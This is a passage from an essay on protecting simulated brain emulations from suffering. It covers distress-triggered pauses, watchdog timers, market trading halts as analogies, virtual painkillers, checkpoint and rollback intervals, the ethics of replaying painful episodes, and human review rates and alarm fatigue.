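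Noise also affects the caps. With this marker, a fifth of all calm time would count as distress, so a total cap of one hour would run out after five calm hours. If the counter adds time only while the CUSUM score is at least three, the same cap would last about 64 hours of calm time. A rule that takes 19 seconds on average to detect distress can't enforce a ten-second episode cap. To enforce that cap, the laboratory would need a better marker, or more frequent readings that each add new information.

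### Halting when the monitor goes silent

An ordinary pause trigger can't pause the emulation if its monitor has crashed, because a crashed monitor sends no alarms. Engineers handle the same problem in cars and spacecraft with a watchdog timer. The timer counts down, and the main program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer.

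For an emulation, the monitor would send a regular all-clear, and the simulator would halt the run if one failed to arrive. The timer, like the caps, should count emulated time. An all-clear for the next 10,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds then allows one emulated second, however fast the emulation runs. An in-loop monitor acts as a very strict watchdog, since every block needs its own all-clear.

Each all-clear message must also show that the monitor has checked recent data, because part of a program can freeze while another part keeps sending messages. The message should include the number of the last step the monitor checked, so that the simulator can reject it if it is out of date. A watchdog still can't help if the monitor is working correctly but the marker doesn't detect the distress.

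The trigger will stop some runs unnecessarily, for instance when a network cable fails. An emulation can stop at any point, so this is a less serious drawback than it would be in an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges have years of experience stopping fast automated processes, and American regulators have published detailed studies of two days of market disruption. On 6 May 2010, in an event known as the flash crash, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. One of the markets at the centre of the crash was for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

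Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down enough to trigger the next. At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the exchange's software calculated that a series of these orders was about to move the price outside a permitted range of six points either way, and it paused trading for five seconds. The price then rebounded, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the federal futures and securities regulators.

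The software acted before the orders went through, much as an in-loop monitor acts before the next block runs. It used a forecast of what the orders would do, which is closer to the prevention Saad and Bradley want than a rule triggered by damage. A simulator could likewise halt when an emulated mouse steps towards a hot plate, before the heat reaches its paw.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing in buyers and leading to the rally. It had an interest in saying so, and we can't tell from a single rebound what would have happened without the pause. According to the regulators' final report, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, which supports part of CME's claim. But although the pause stopped the market, the selling program that had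 helped to start the fall kept running until 2:51.

The pause also did not protect other markets. A second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Moise and Flaherty (2017) report in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Some market participants told regulators that slowing trade at the New York Stock Exchange had made matters worse by sending orders elsewhere, while others thought it had helped. An emulation spread over many computers needs to halt on all of them at the same step, because if one stopped and the rest continued, the emulated brain would suddenly lose the part running on that computer.

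The most important difference is that traders kept thinking during those five seconds, and some decided to buy, whereas nothing happens inside a halted emulation. If staff restart it unchanged, it will continue from the same state, in the same pain, so a pause can only help if a person or an automated system changes the conditions before the restart.

Pausing does much less harm to an emulation than to a market, though. People who need to sell during a trading halt can't, which is a reason to keep it short. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds had worked well that day but might be too short after major news. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause outside American trading hours when a price moves more than 3.5% within an hour. If a halted emulation feels nothing, it loses only contact with the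 outside world by waiting an hour instead of five seconds.

### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, the exchanges adopted a rule for individual securities that combines a threshold with a persistence window. The rule sets a band around each security's recent average price. If the quoted price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes. Moise and Flaherty found that most moves to the edge reversed within the 15 seconds, so the window prevented many needless halts. An emulation would need a similar window, measured in emulated time, because 15 seconds of real time is more than four emulated hours at k = 1,000.

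After the rule replaced simpler circuit breakers, pauses became rarer in the most heavily traded securities and more common in the others. A laboratory that tunes a trigger on one emulation and then uses it on another should likewise expect the frequency of pauses to change.

On 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, the rule triggered trading halts across the American market. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, while ICI, the fund industry's trade association, put the number at more than 1,300. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 such funds paused at least once.

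The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, 90 of which paused trading. (The covering memo gives 90 as the number that did not pause, but the detailed figures show that 90 did.) Fifty funds paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. ICI blamed the exchanges for not coordinating how trading restarted. Whatever the cause, the halts did not remove it, and an emulation that restarts in the same pain would keep triggering the pause. A sensible trigger would block automatic restarts after a second halt for the same reason.

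The bands limit movement in both directions, so a quick recovery can set them off just as a crash does. A trigger that reacted to any sudden change in brain activity would have the same fault, and might freeze an emulation as its pain was beginning to fade.

In Gerig and Murphy's sample of 926 funds, 78% of those that paused had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes of trading, even though the bands were then twice as wide as later in the day. A neural simulation may also take a while to settle after it starts, and its first readings could look like distress. Ignoring them would be risky, since a badly set-up emulation could be in distress from its first step. Starting with short blocks and lengthening them once the readings are steady would be better.

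The most worrying failure was that a market-wide trading halt did not trigger. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index should stop all American share trading for 15 minutes. That morning the largest fund that follows the index fell as much as 7.8% below its previous close, but the published index fell only 5.2%. Many of the index's companies had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, so the index still used their prices from the previous Friday, according to an SEC staff research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. An emulation's monitor could make the same mistake if data from one part of the brain arrived late and the monitor used old values instead. Such a monitor should not report that the emulation is safe until the missing data arrive.

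We can't tell from either trading day whether a pause trigger would detect an emulation's suffering. Everyone agrees on what a price is, and regulators can study every trade after a bad day. But nobody can check a distress marker against the distress itself, so if a trigger missed an emulation's suffering, people might never find out.

### Virtual painkillers

An emulation paused while in pain will still be in pain when it restarts, unless something changes. Sandberg's virtual painkillers are one way to relieve it. Real opioids such as morphine attach to receptors on certain neurons, making those neurons less likely to fire and pass on pain signals. A simulator could produce the same effect by altering those neurons directly, provided the model includes the receptors or a good substitute for them. The models that now run on Loihi 2 and Fugaku do not include this chemistry.

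A virtual drug could work faster than a real one. Morphine takes minutes to reach the brain and act, and an emulation that reproduced its passage through the blood would wait just as long in emulated time. But staff could set the receptors directly to the state the drug would produce, and relief would begin at the next step of the simulation.

Deleting an emulation's pain circuits would leave a brain unlike any normal human's, and we could no longer use the dancing-qualia argument to infer what it felt. Saad and Bradley give this as a reason to copy the effects of real painkillers instead. People who have taken painkillers can tell us what the drugs do, so Saad and Bradley suggest extending their test to emulations that match a person on such a drug. They also mention pain asymbolia, a condition in which people still feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. An emulation with an artificial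 version might keep the warning without the suffering. People who can't feel pain at all tend to injure themselves and die young, though this matters less for an emulation if staff can repair its virtual body.

The main danger is that the drug may lower the marker without relieving the distress. If the marker measures activity in the neurons that the drug suppresses, it will fall whether or not the emulation feels better. Laboratories therefore also need a sign of relief that the drug doesn't directly affect, such as an emulated mouse going back to eating and grooming. They already have an incentive to reduce the appearance of suffering, and a painkiller that worked only on the marker would let them do so without noticing.

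A painkiller could ruin an experiment, especially one about pain. The simulator could give it automatically while the run continues, which would suit an emulation that shares a virtual world with others and can't stop without disrupting them. In most other cases, pausing first is safer. Choosing the drug and dose then takes no emulated time, and the run can restart for a few emulated seconds to check whether the drug has worked.

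### A stop the emulation can request

An emulated person could stop the simulation with a spoken phrase or a button in the virtual world. This would cover loneliness, dread and other distress that automatic markers might miss. Rules for research on humans already let volunteers withdraw at any time.

An emulated person's request to pause has to work without staff, because if staff take even ten minutes to respond, the person waits almost a week of subjective time at k = 1,000. If the simulator checks for the request after every block, the wait is at most one block, and the person's reaction time will usually be the longest part of the delay.

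An emulation might be too panicked or confused to press a pause button, or a fault might paralyse it. It might also be afraid to stop, because the laboratory could delete it or never restart it. A watchdog can deal with the first problem by halting the run unless the emulated person confirms every few emulated hours that they want to continue. The interval would have to be longer at night to let them sleep, and the other triggers would have to cover the gap.

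Fear and pressure are harder to deal with. A laboratory that can adjust an emulation's goals, as OpenMind does with Emma, could also train it never to ask for a stop, and the lack of requests would then be no evidence that it wanted to continue. An outside body could reduce this risk by keeping the record of requests and forbidding any training that makes them less frequent. The emulation also can't ask to start again once it has stopped, so it should agree beforehand with the laboratory on when the run will resume and who may decide otherwise.

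Mice can't give consent, but researchers could teach an emulated mouse that pressing a lever ends an unpleasant stimulus. The simulator could then count each press as evidence of distress. Some presses would be accidental or playful, but the CUSUM score can allow for these if researchers first measure how often the mouse presses the lever when it is calm.

A chatbot already has a limited version of the self-requested stop. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation in its chat application when a user was persistently abusive and attempts to redirect the exchange had failed. The user can start a new conversation straight away. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status and presented the feature as a precaution that took little effort.

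## Checkpoints, rollback and replay

A paused emulation exists only in the computer's memory, and a power cut would destroy it. A checkpoint saves the emulation's state to disk. Staff can also use an earlier checkpoint to restore the emulation to its state before a problem began.

### What a checkpoint must contain

A run restarted from a checkpoint should continue exactly as it would have without the interruption, so the checkpoint must store more than the voltage of every neuron. *Distributed Compressed Sparse Row Format for Spiking Neural Network Simulation* (Wang, 2023) proposes a file format that records the connections, the state of each neuron and synapse, and the spikes in transit, which have left one neuron but not yet reached the next. In the fly-brain model that Wang and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 chips, every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, so a file without the spikes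 in transit would lose every spike fired in the last 1.8 milliseconds.

Many models also use random numbers, for example to imitate signals from the senses. A computer generates these by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed. The checkpoint must include the generator's current state, or the restarted run will draw different numbers and soon diverge from the original. It must also include the state of the virtual body and its surroundings. To reproduce what happened after the checkpoint, staff also need a log of everything that reached the emulation from outside.

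The size of a checkpoint file depends mainly on whether the synapses can change. If the model learns, every checkpoint must include the synapses' strengths; otherwise, the laboratory can save the synapses once and leave them out of later checkpoints. Wang saved the benchmark model of a square millimetre of cortex, which has 300 million synapses, in about 12 gigabytes. A version with four times as many synapses took 49 gigabytes. Both files use about 40 bytes per synapse, partly because the format is plain text.

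Wang and colleagues estimate that the human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. At one byte per synapse, their strengths alone would fill roughly a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Saving them at a terabyte per second would take about 17 minutes, or about 11 hours at 40 bytes per synapse.

A human-scale model that can't learn needs a much smaller checkpoint file. If each of 86 billion neurons takes 20 bytes, the file is under two terabytes and takes about two seconds to write. But an emulated person whose synapses never changed would probably form no lasting memories, so most human emulations would need the larger file. The simulator could shorten the write by saving only the synapses that have changed since the last checkpoint.

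### The interval that wastes the least computing time

Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely wastes work when the run has to go back. Let S be the time a write takes, F the average time between stops that force a return to a checkpoint, and T the interval between checkpoints. Writing takes up a fraction S/T of the time. A stop comes, on average, halfway through an interval and loses T/2 of work, which is a fraction T/(2F). The total waste is

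S/T + T/(2F)

It is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × S × F)

Young published this formula in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) rederive it in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. With a two-second write and a stop every six minutes, T is about 38 seconds, or 10.5 emulated hours at k = 1,000. The table gives this and other illustrative cases.

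| Write time | Average time between stops | Best interval (clock) | The same at k = 1,000 (emulated) | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 6 minutes | 38 seconds | 10.5 hours | 10.5% |
| 2 seconds | 1 day | 9.8 minutes | 6.8 days | 0.7% |
| 17 minutes | 1 day | 3.7 hours | 152 days | 15% |
| 17 minutes | 30 days | 20 hours | 2.3 years | 2.8% |

Daly refined the formula to allow for the time R that a restart takes:

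T = √(2 × S × (F + R)) − S

With a ten-second restart, the 38 seconds become 36.5, or 10.1 emulated hours. According to *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016), this estimate is excellent as long as the interval and the write together take less than half the average time between stops. Both formulas fail unless writes and restarts are short compared with F, according to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013). A learning human emulation that stopped every six minutes would rarely finish a 17-minute write.

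The formula does not include the speed ratio, so a faster emulation has the same checkpoint interval in clock time but a longer one in emulated time. At k = 10,000, a 38-second interval is more than four days of emulated time. A more reliable computer also leads to longer intervals.

When a distress marker pauses the run, the emulation's state stays intact in memory, and nothing is lost unless staff decide to roll back.

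### Saving more often for the emulation's sake

In Young's formula, lost work is computer time, which the laboratory can recover by running the program again. When an emulated person is restored from a checkpoint, the lost work is the part of their life since that checkpoint was saved.

Suppose a trigger halts a run after 20 emulated seconds of distress, and staff want to restart from before it began. With checkpoints 10.5 hours apart, the last calm one is on average about five hours old, so the emulated person loses about five hours of memories to remove 20 seconds of distress. In his interview with Live Science, Sandberg spoke of "partial deaths", in which someone is restored from a backup without the memories formed since. Losing five hours would be a very small partial death, while losing 152 days would be a much larger one.

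The formula can take this into account. If a lost second of the subject's life counts as much as w lost seconds of computing, the second part of the waste grows by a factor of w, and the best interval becomes

T = √(2 × S × F / w)

With w = 100, the interval between stops falls from 38 seconds to 3.8, or about one emulated hour. The run then takes about 50% longer, because it stops for two seconds after every 3.8. Nobody knows the right value of w, but a laboratory that uses Young's formula unchanged is in effect setting w to 1.

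Checkpoints add less time if the computer doesn't have to stop for them. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* explains that some machines halt the program while they write a checkpoint, and others keep computing. An emulation wouldn't feel the halts, so the choice affects only clock time.

Distress that staff discover late is a harder problem, because the most recent checkpoints will already contain it. Computers have similar silent errors, which corrupt a calculation long before anyone notices. Saxena and colleagues find that when detection takes very long, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation however late the error is detected. The results may differ because of how many old checkpoints the computer keeps. If it keeps only the latest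 and the interval is short, the error is probably already in the file, but a long series lets staff go back as far as they need.

Keeping every checkpoint would be expensive, but a laboratory could keep only those about 1, 2, 4 and 8 emulated hours old, and so on, doubling the age each time. Fifteen checkpoints would then reach back nearly two emulated years. If the distress began more than an emulated hour ago, rolling back to the last checkpoint before it began would discard at most about twice the time since then.

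Frequent checkpoints also help staff find out when the distress began. If the marker caught it, the log of readings shows when, and the log takes very little storage. If an emulated mouse turns out to have been miserable in a way that no marker detects, investigators have to compare saved states and look for the first that seems wrong. A single checkpoint records voltages and synapse strengths but only the last few milliseconds of spikes, so saving a few emulated seconds of activity with each one would make the comparison much easier.

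### Whether a pause does harm

An emulation can't notice a pause while it lasts. Surgeons already do something similar to people. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* discusses an operation that halts all patterned activity in the brain for up to an hour, after which patients recover. The patient in the essay is terrified beforehand, and imagines the doctor handing a drooling zombie back to his wife. His fear of not coming back is understandable, but a checkpoint makes that outcome less likely for an emulation.

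*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that a person could survive as an emulation much as people survive a coma, and that moving an emulation from one computer to another need not be objectionable if the emulation consents. Pausing an emulation on the same computer changes less than turning a person into an emulation or moving an emulation to another computer.

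The harm of a pause comes from what happens outside the paused emulation. If an emulation's friends keep running at k = 1,000 while staff pause it for a 64-hour weekend, they will be more than seven years older when it resumes. Pausing everyone in the virtual world together avoids this, but it means stopping many emulations for the sake of one.

A pause also gives an emulated person no rest. If staff pause someone in the middle of a cramp on Friday and restart them on Monday, that person will feel one continuous cramp unless staff first edit the saved state to relieve it.

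Storage without an end date is more troubling. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry about emulations that go wrong, perhaps because of a fault resembling severe mental illness. If we may not end the life of a biological human in that condition, we may not end the emulation's either. Laboratories could end up with many "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

Pausing partly solves this problem, because a stored patient doesn't suffer and needs disk space but no processors. Bostrom and Shulman suggest setting aside around 0.1% of an AI system's running budget to store it, so that someone could later revive it and improve its life. They are writing about the most advanced current systems, but their reason applies at least as well to a sick emulation.

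On the other hand, a stored patient whom nobody ever restarts has lost as much as a deleted one, because both miss the same years of life. Bradley and Saad argue that deleting a person like Emma would normally wrong her seriously, and that if she could have lived indefinitely, she might lose far more by dying than a human does. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand to be run from time to time. That demand is reasonable if the emulation is merely unwell, but granting it would be cruel if the emulation would wake in agony.

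Storing an emulation is still better than deleting it or letting it continue to suffer while there is some prospect of a cure, provided that the laboratory has set a date to review the case. Without a date, the laboratory can easily put off the decision indefinitely.

Stored checkpoints also need protection. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping, and an emulation saved while in pain will resume in pain, no matter who runs it. These risks are a reason to encrypt checkpoints and delete those that nobody needs. Deleting a spare checkpoint while the original lives on doesn't end anyone's life, because the spare has never been run and has had no experiences of its own.

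### Whether rollback undoes the harm

Distress that an emulation felt before a rollback may still count, even though the rollback leaves no memory of it and no other trace in the emulation's brain.

*An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a forum post, begins with a case of this kind, in which someone grabs John Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body to exactly their earlier state. The author is confident that this is wrong, because we shouldn't inflict pain even if it leaves no record or consequence. Few of the replies dispute this.

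A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how a mistake can arise here. A patient wakes in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agony yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have one hour of agony later today and then forget that. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. But this preference is about when the pain comes. If he had the longer operation, he was in agony for ten hours, and he would have begged for an anaesthetic even if he had known that he would forget everything.

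Rollback does prevent some harm, because it removes the fear, the bad memories and whatever the emulation learned from its pain. Bradley and Saad count painful memories among the ways Emma suffers, and OpenMind would at least spare her those by routinely erasing her memory. But an emulation that can't remember its mistreatment can't complain about it, so the record has to be kept where a rollback can't erase it.

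Rolling an emulation back to a checkpoint should not reset the counters that enforce the caps on distress. If it did, a program could restart the run from a calm checkpoint every time a one-hour cap ran out. In a sixteen-hour night at k = 1,000, the emulation could go through nearly two years of distress, an hour at a time, without ever breaking the cap. The totals for distress and for run length should therefore stay outside the saved state and never go down. If an emulation has used 40 minutes of its hour and staff return it to a point where it had used five, it still has 20 minutes left.

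Some limits do depend on what the emulation's own brain has been through. If an emulation is restored to its third day alone, its brain has experienced only three days of isolation, even if an earlier version endured thirty. A laboratory that limits unbroken isolation therefore needs a second counter that rolls back with the emulation. The episode counter can also restart from zero if the emulation was calm at the checkpoint.

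### Running a painful segment again

To find out what went wrong, investigators can load the last checkpoint at which the emulation was calm, supply the same random numbers and inputs, and replay the whole episode. At k = 1,000, ten emulated minutes take 0.6 seconds, so they might replay the episode many times. If each run hurts, twelve runs add up to two hours of subjective pain.

Whether each run adds pain depends on how we count identical experiences. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. Bostrom calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no moral objection to it on those grounds. He finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact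 copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

He then makes a stronger case from cosmology. The universe is quite likely infinite, and in an infinite universe every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, every possible pain would already exist, and nothing we did could add to it. Since we obviously can cause pain, Unification must be false.

Copies at other times count as well. If Unification were true, Bostrom says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never existed before, and stop at 10:34 because some other brain had already been through the states that came next. A replay is a copy at another time, and Bostrom and Shulman say that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one.

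The philosopher Arnold Zuboff takes the opposite view. In *One Self* (Zuboff, 1990), he compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are only one novel, with one Huck. Similarly, he thinks an experience that occurs in two brains, or at two times, is a single experience.

Zuboff's argument uses two identical brains on a table, both receiving the same signals. A scientist swaps a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other. It seems that you stay where you were, and the same is true after the second, third and fourth swaps. But by then all the matter has changed sides, as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, in which case you would have moved. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that the swaps are no evidence about the number of experiences, because there are two streams throughout, one for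 each brain, whether we say that the brains moved or only their matter did.

One participant in another forum debate, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, asks whether two identical streams of experience might both be real without being twice as valuable as one. This compromise has some appeal for pleasures, but for pain it implies that a second sufferer matters less because someone else has felt exactly the same, which is hard to accept.

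Zuboff's view makes a replay harmless only if the replay is exact. If investigators change an input, try a painkiller or draw new random numbers, the experience is different and any pain in it is new. Investigators will usually want these altered replays, so the view is of little help in the laboratory, even to someone who firmly believes it. A laboratory that gives Duplication even odds should count a dozen exact replays of ten painful minutes as one hour of expected pain, and a dozen altered replays as two hours.

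As an alternative to checkpoints, engineers sometimes run a program on two computers at once so that one can take over if the other fails. On Bostrom's account, doing this with an emulation in pain would create two streams of pain if each computer could respond separately to a different input. Duplicating every small component and merging the outputs at each step would not create a second stream, because no single component does enough to support an experience. Laboratories that want protection against crashes should therefore use checkpoints or duplicate components in this way.

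### Reading a recording instead

Investigators can avoid most of this if the simulator records the emulation's activity the first time. They can then search the recording for the moment when the distress began, without running the emulation again.

A full recording of a human brain, with one byte per synapse every millisecond, would take 120 petabytes per emulated second, according to the forum puzzle. Recording only the spikes would take much less. At eight bytes per spike, the fly brain in its quiet sugar test would produce about 10 gigabytes per emulated day. A human brain whose neurons fired once a second would produce about 0.7 terabytes per emulated second, which is manageable in real time but not at k = 1,000. A fast human emulation might have to keep the last few emulated minutes in memory and overwrite them unless a trigger goes off, much as a flight recorder does.

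The forum puzzle uses five scenarios to show how hard it is to decide whether a recording could hurt too. In the first, John Smith is tortured. In the second, a computer simulates his brain being tortured. In the third, the computer loads each saved step of that simulation into memory and overwrites it with the next. The fourth is the same, except that the steps are encrypted and the key is lost. In the fifth, the encryption is so thorough that the computer is just writing random bytes, which can't possibly matter morally. The puzzle's author sees no clear place to draw a line between the first scenario and the last.

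Several replies draw the line between the simulation and the recording. The simulation works out each state from the one before, while the recording only fetches states that the computer worked out earlier, so the torture took place when the computer first ran the simulation. Another participant would count any process that computes all the states of the tortured brain as torture, however it stores them, and was inclined to add up repeated computations. Neither position implies that reading a file is torture, and anyone who thinks it is would have to explain why reading random bytes is harmless.

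It is less clear whether feeding a recording back into the neurons produces consciousness. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagined recording every spike in a person's brain during a conscious experience and then playing the spikes back into the same neurons. In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), they simulated a tiny version with five cortical neurons and two inputs. A green light turned on both inputs and made all five neurons fire. They recorded the voltages and replayed them through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only when the two differ.

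When Gidon and colleagues replay the recording without any light, the clamp supplies all the missing input. When they show the green light again during the replay, the neurons already do what the recording requires, so the clamp injects nothing. Yet the network no longer responds to the light in the sense that matters to a functionalist, because with the clamp on, its activity would be the same under red light, blue light or darkness. If consciousness depends on computation, the clamp has changed it without injecting anything. Gidon and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that consciousness comes from computation.

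Functionalists can accept the odd result and say that a replay that could not have gone differently feels like nothing. People who think the activity itself produces the experience will expect the replay to hurt. The dispute is unlikely to end soon, but investigators can avoid it by plotting and searching the recorded spikes without using them to drive simulated neurons.

A recording can't show whether a different drug would have worked or whether the distress would have passed by itself. To find out, the investigators have to run the emulation again, and the emulated time it spends in distress should count towards the same caps as the original run. They can keep the rerun short by starting from the last checkpoint before the onset and stopping as soon as the marker responds.

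## Human review after a pause and the speed it allows

A halted emulation feels nothing while it waits, so a reviewer need not hurry for its sake. But reviews delay the research, and if alarms are frequent, review time soon limits how fast the emulation can run. No rule currently requires anyone to review a paused emulation. The procedure below is a suggestion, and the speeds are illustrative calculations.

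### What the reviewer decides

The reviewer reads the recording of the emulated minutes before the halt and judges whether the alarm was real. Hospitals have useful definitions for this. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients' rooms in a children's hospital and counted an alarm as valid if it correctly reported the child's condition, and as actionable if staff also did something about it or should have. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about a child's condition were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%.

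An emulated mouse that pulls its paw off a hot plate after four seconds may set off a valid alarm that needs no action, because the pain is over and the experiment's plan allowed for it.

A reviewer needs evidence other than the marker to judge validity. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against other signals and judged 88.8% of them false. For example, an alarm was false if the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but blood pressure hadn't fallen. A reviewer could likewise check whether an emulated mouse had stopped eating or was guarding a paw, but no measurement can confirm suffering the way blood pressure can confirm that a heart has stopped, so the judgment will be less certain.

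If the alarm was false, or the distress was brief and planned, the reviewer resumes the run. If the distress continues, the reviewer first gives the emulation a virtual painkiller or changes its surroundings. A rollback makes more sense when the episode has left a lasting fear that a painkiller won't remove. If the cause will recur and nobody can fix it, the reviewer ends the run and stores the emulation.

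A second reader would catch some mistakes, and an emulation can stay paused while its reviewers settle a disagreement. In the children's hospital, a physician checked 4,674 verdicts by research assistants, and only 54 needed a third opinion. Brain recordings are harder to judge. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* (Koren, Herta and colleagues, 2018), two specialists classified six-hour recordings of patients' brain activity, and a third had to help with about 30% of them.

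### The ceiling on speed

Let F be the emulated time between false alarms and r the clock time that each review takes, both in hours. The run needs F/k clock hours to reach the next alarm and then stops for r hours, so

effective speed = F / (F/k + r)

This is the formula for a monitor inside the loop, with a person replacing the automatic check. On a faster computer, F/k shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so the effective speed can never exceed F/r.

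With one false alarm per 100 emulated hours, a run at k = 1,000 reaches an alarm after six minutes on average. If the review then takes ten minutes, the emulation lives 100 hours in 16 minutes, an effective speed of 375 times real time. Faster hardware could not raise this above 600, because the review would still take ten minutes. With one false alarm per 10 emulated hours, the emulation runs for an average of 36 seconds between reviews.

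| Speed while running (k) | Effective speed, one alarm per 100 hours | Effective speed, one alarm per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 375 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 566 | 59.6 |
| No limit | 600 | 60 |

The review time r has to include the wait for a reviewer to start. If reviewers work eight hours a day, the 375-times run covers 3,000 emulated hours during those hours. The first alarm after they leave comes about six minutes later and stops the run until morning. Over the whole day, the run averages about 129 times real time.

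The closest evidence on F comes from software that detects epileptic seizures in EEG, electrode recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a clinical trial protocol, gives a median of 0.3 false detections per hour for such software, or one every 3.3 hours. If each review takes ten minutes, that rate limits the emulation to 20 times real time. The lowest rate, 0.08 per hour, would allow 75 times, and the highest, 5.38, would allow barely more than real time. Early distress markers may produce more false detections, because specialists know what a seizure looks like on an EEG far better than anyone knows what distress looks like in an emulation.

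A very good marker would nearly remove the ceiling on speed. The CUSUM rule with a limit of 12 gave one false alarm in 431 emulated days, which would allow a speed of about 62,000 times real time. This assumes independent readings, and readings from real brains won't be independent, but it shows that a laboratory can gain much more from a better marker than from a faster computer.

Ten minutes may also be too little for a review. According to *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, readers in one study took an average of 38 minutes to review 24 hours of raw EEG. A summary display cut this to 8 minutes, with 87.3% sensitivity for seizures. In a study by Koren and colleagues, four readers using software to assist them averaged 3.3 minutes for six hours of EEG, but individual readers recognised between 68% and 97% of the recordings with seizure activity.

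A reviewer would normally read only the minutes around an alarm. If a laboratory wanted someone to read everything, the effective speed could not exceed the reading speed, even with no false alarms. At the rates above, the limit is about 38 times real time for raw recordings and 180 times with the summary display.

### Faster computers, same reviewers

Sandberg (2018) gives a reason to expect this gap to widen in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (*Foresight*). He argues that computation is still far from its physical speed limits, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs. He calls the speeding up of automated processes "time compression" and argues that people may lose control of these processes because they can't keep track of them.

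An automatic pause keeps the emulation from getting ahead of its reviewer, but it lowers the effective speed. A faster computer raises k in the formula but not r, the time each review takes. With one alarm per 100 emulated hours, a computer ten times faster therefore raises the effective speed only from 375 to 566 times real time.

Sandberg also warns that speedups can reduce safety under competitive pressure. Suppose two laboratories run the same study at k = 1,000 with one false alarm per 10 emulated hours. One reviews every alarm and takes a year, while the other ignores the alarms and finishes in three weeks. If both had a marker with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the careful laboratory would finish in about 24 days, and the few days saved by skipping review would hardly be worth the scandal. The temptation to skip review is greatest when markers give the most false alarms. Funders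 or journals could reduce it by asking every laboratory for its record of reviews, though this wouldn't affect a company that doesn't publish.

### Alarm fatigue

People may respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, when most of them turn out not to matter. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospitals have plenty of alarms to study it with. In 31 days, Drew and colleagues recorded 2,558,760 alarms from 461 adults in intensive care. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

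In the 2015 study at the children's hospital, nurses in intensive care took longer to reach a patient whose monitor had recently given many alarms that needed no action. With fewer than 30 such alarms in the previous two hours, the median response time to a potentially critical alarm was 1.6 minutes. With 30 to 79 it was 6.3 minutes, and with 80 or more it was 16 minutes. On the ward the median did not rise steadily, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rose from 18 minutes to 58. The study followed only 36 nurses and couldn't adjust for how busy they were, so fatigue may not fully explain the delays.

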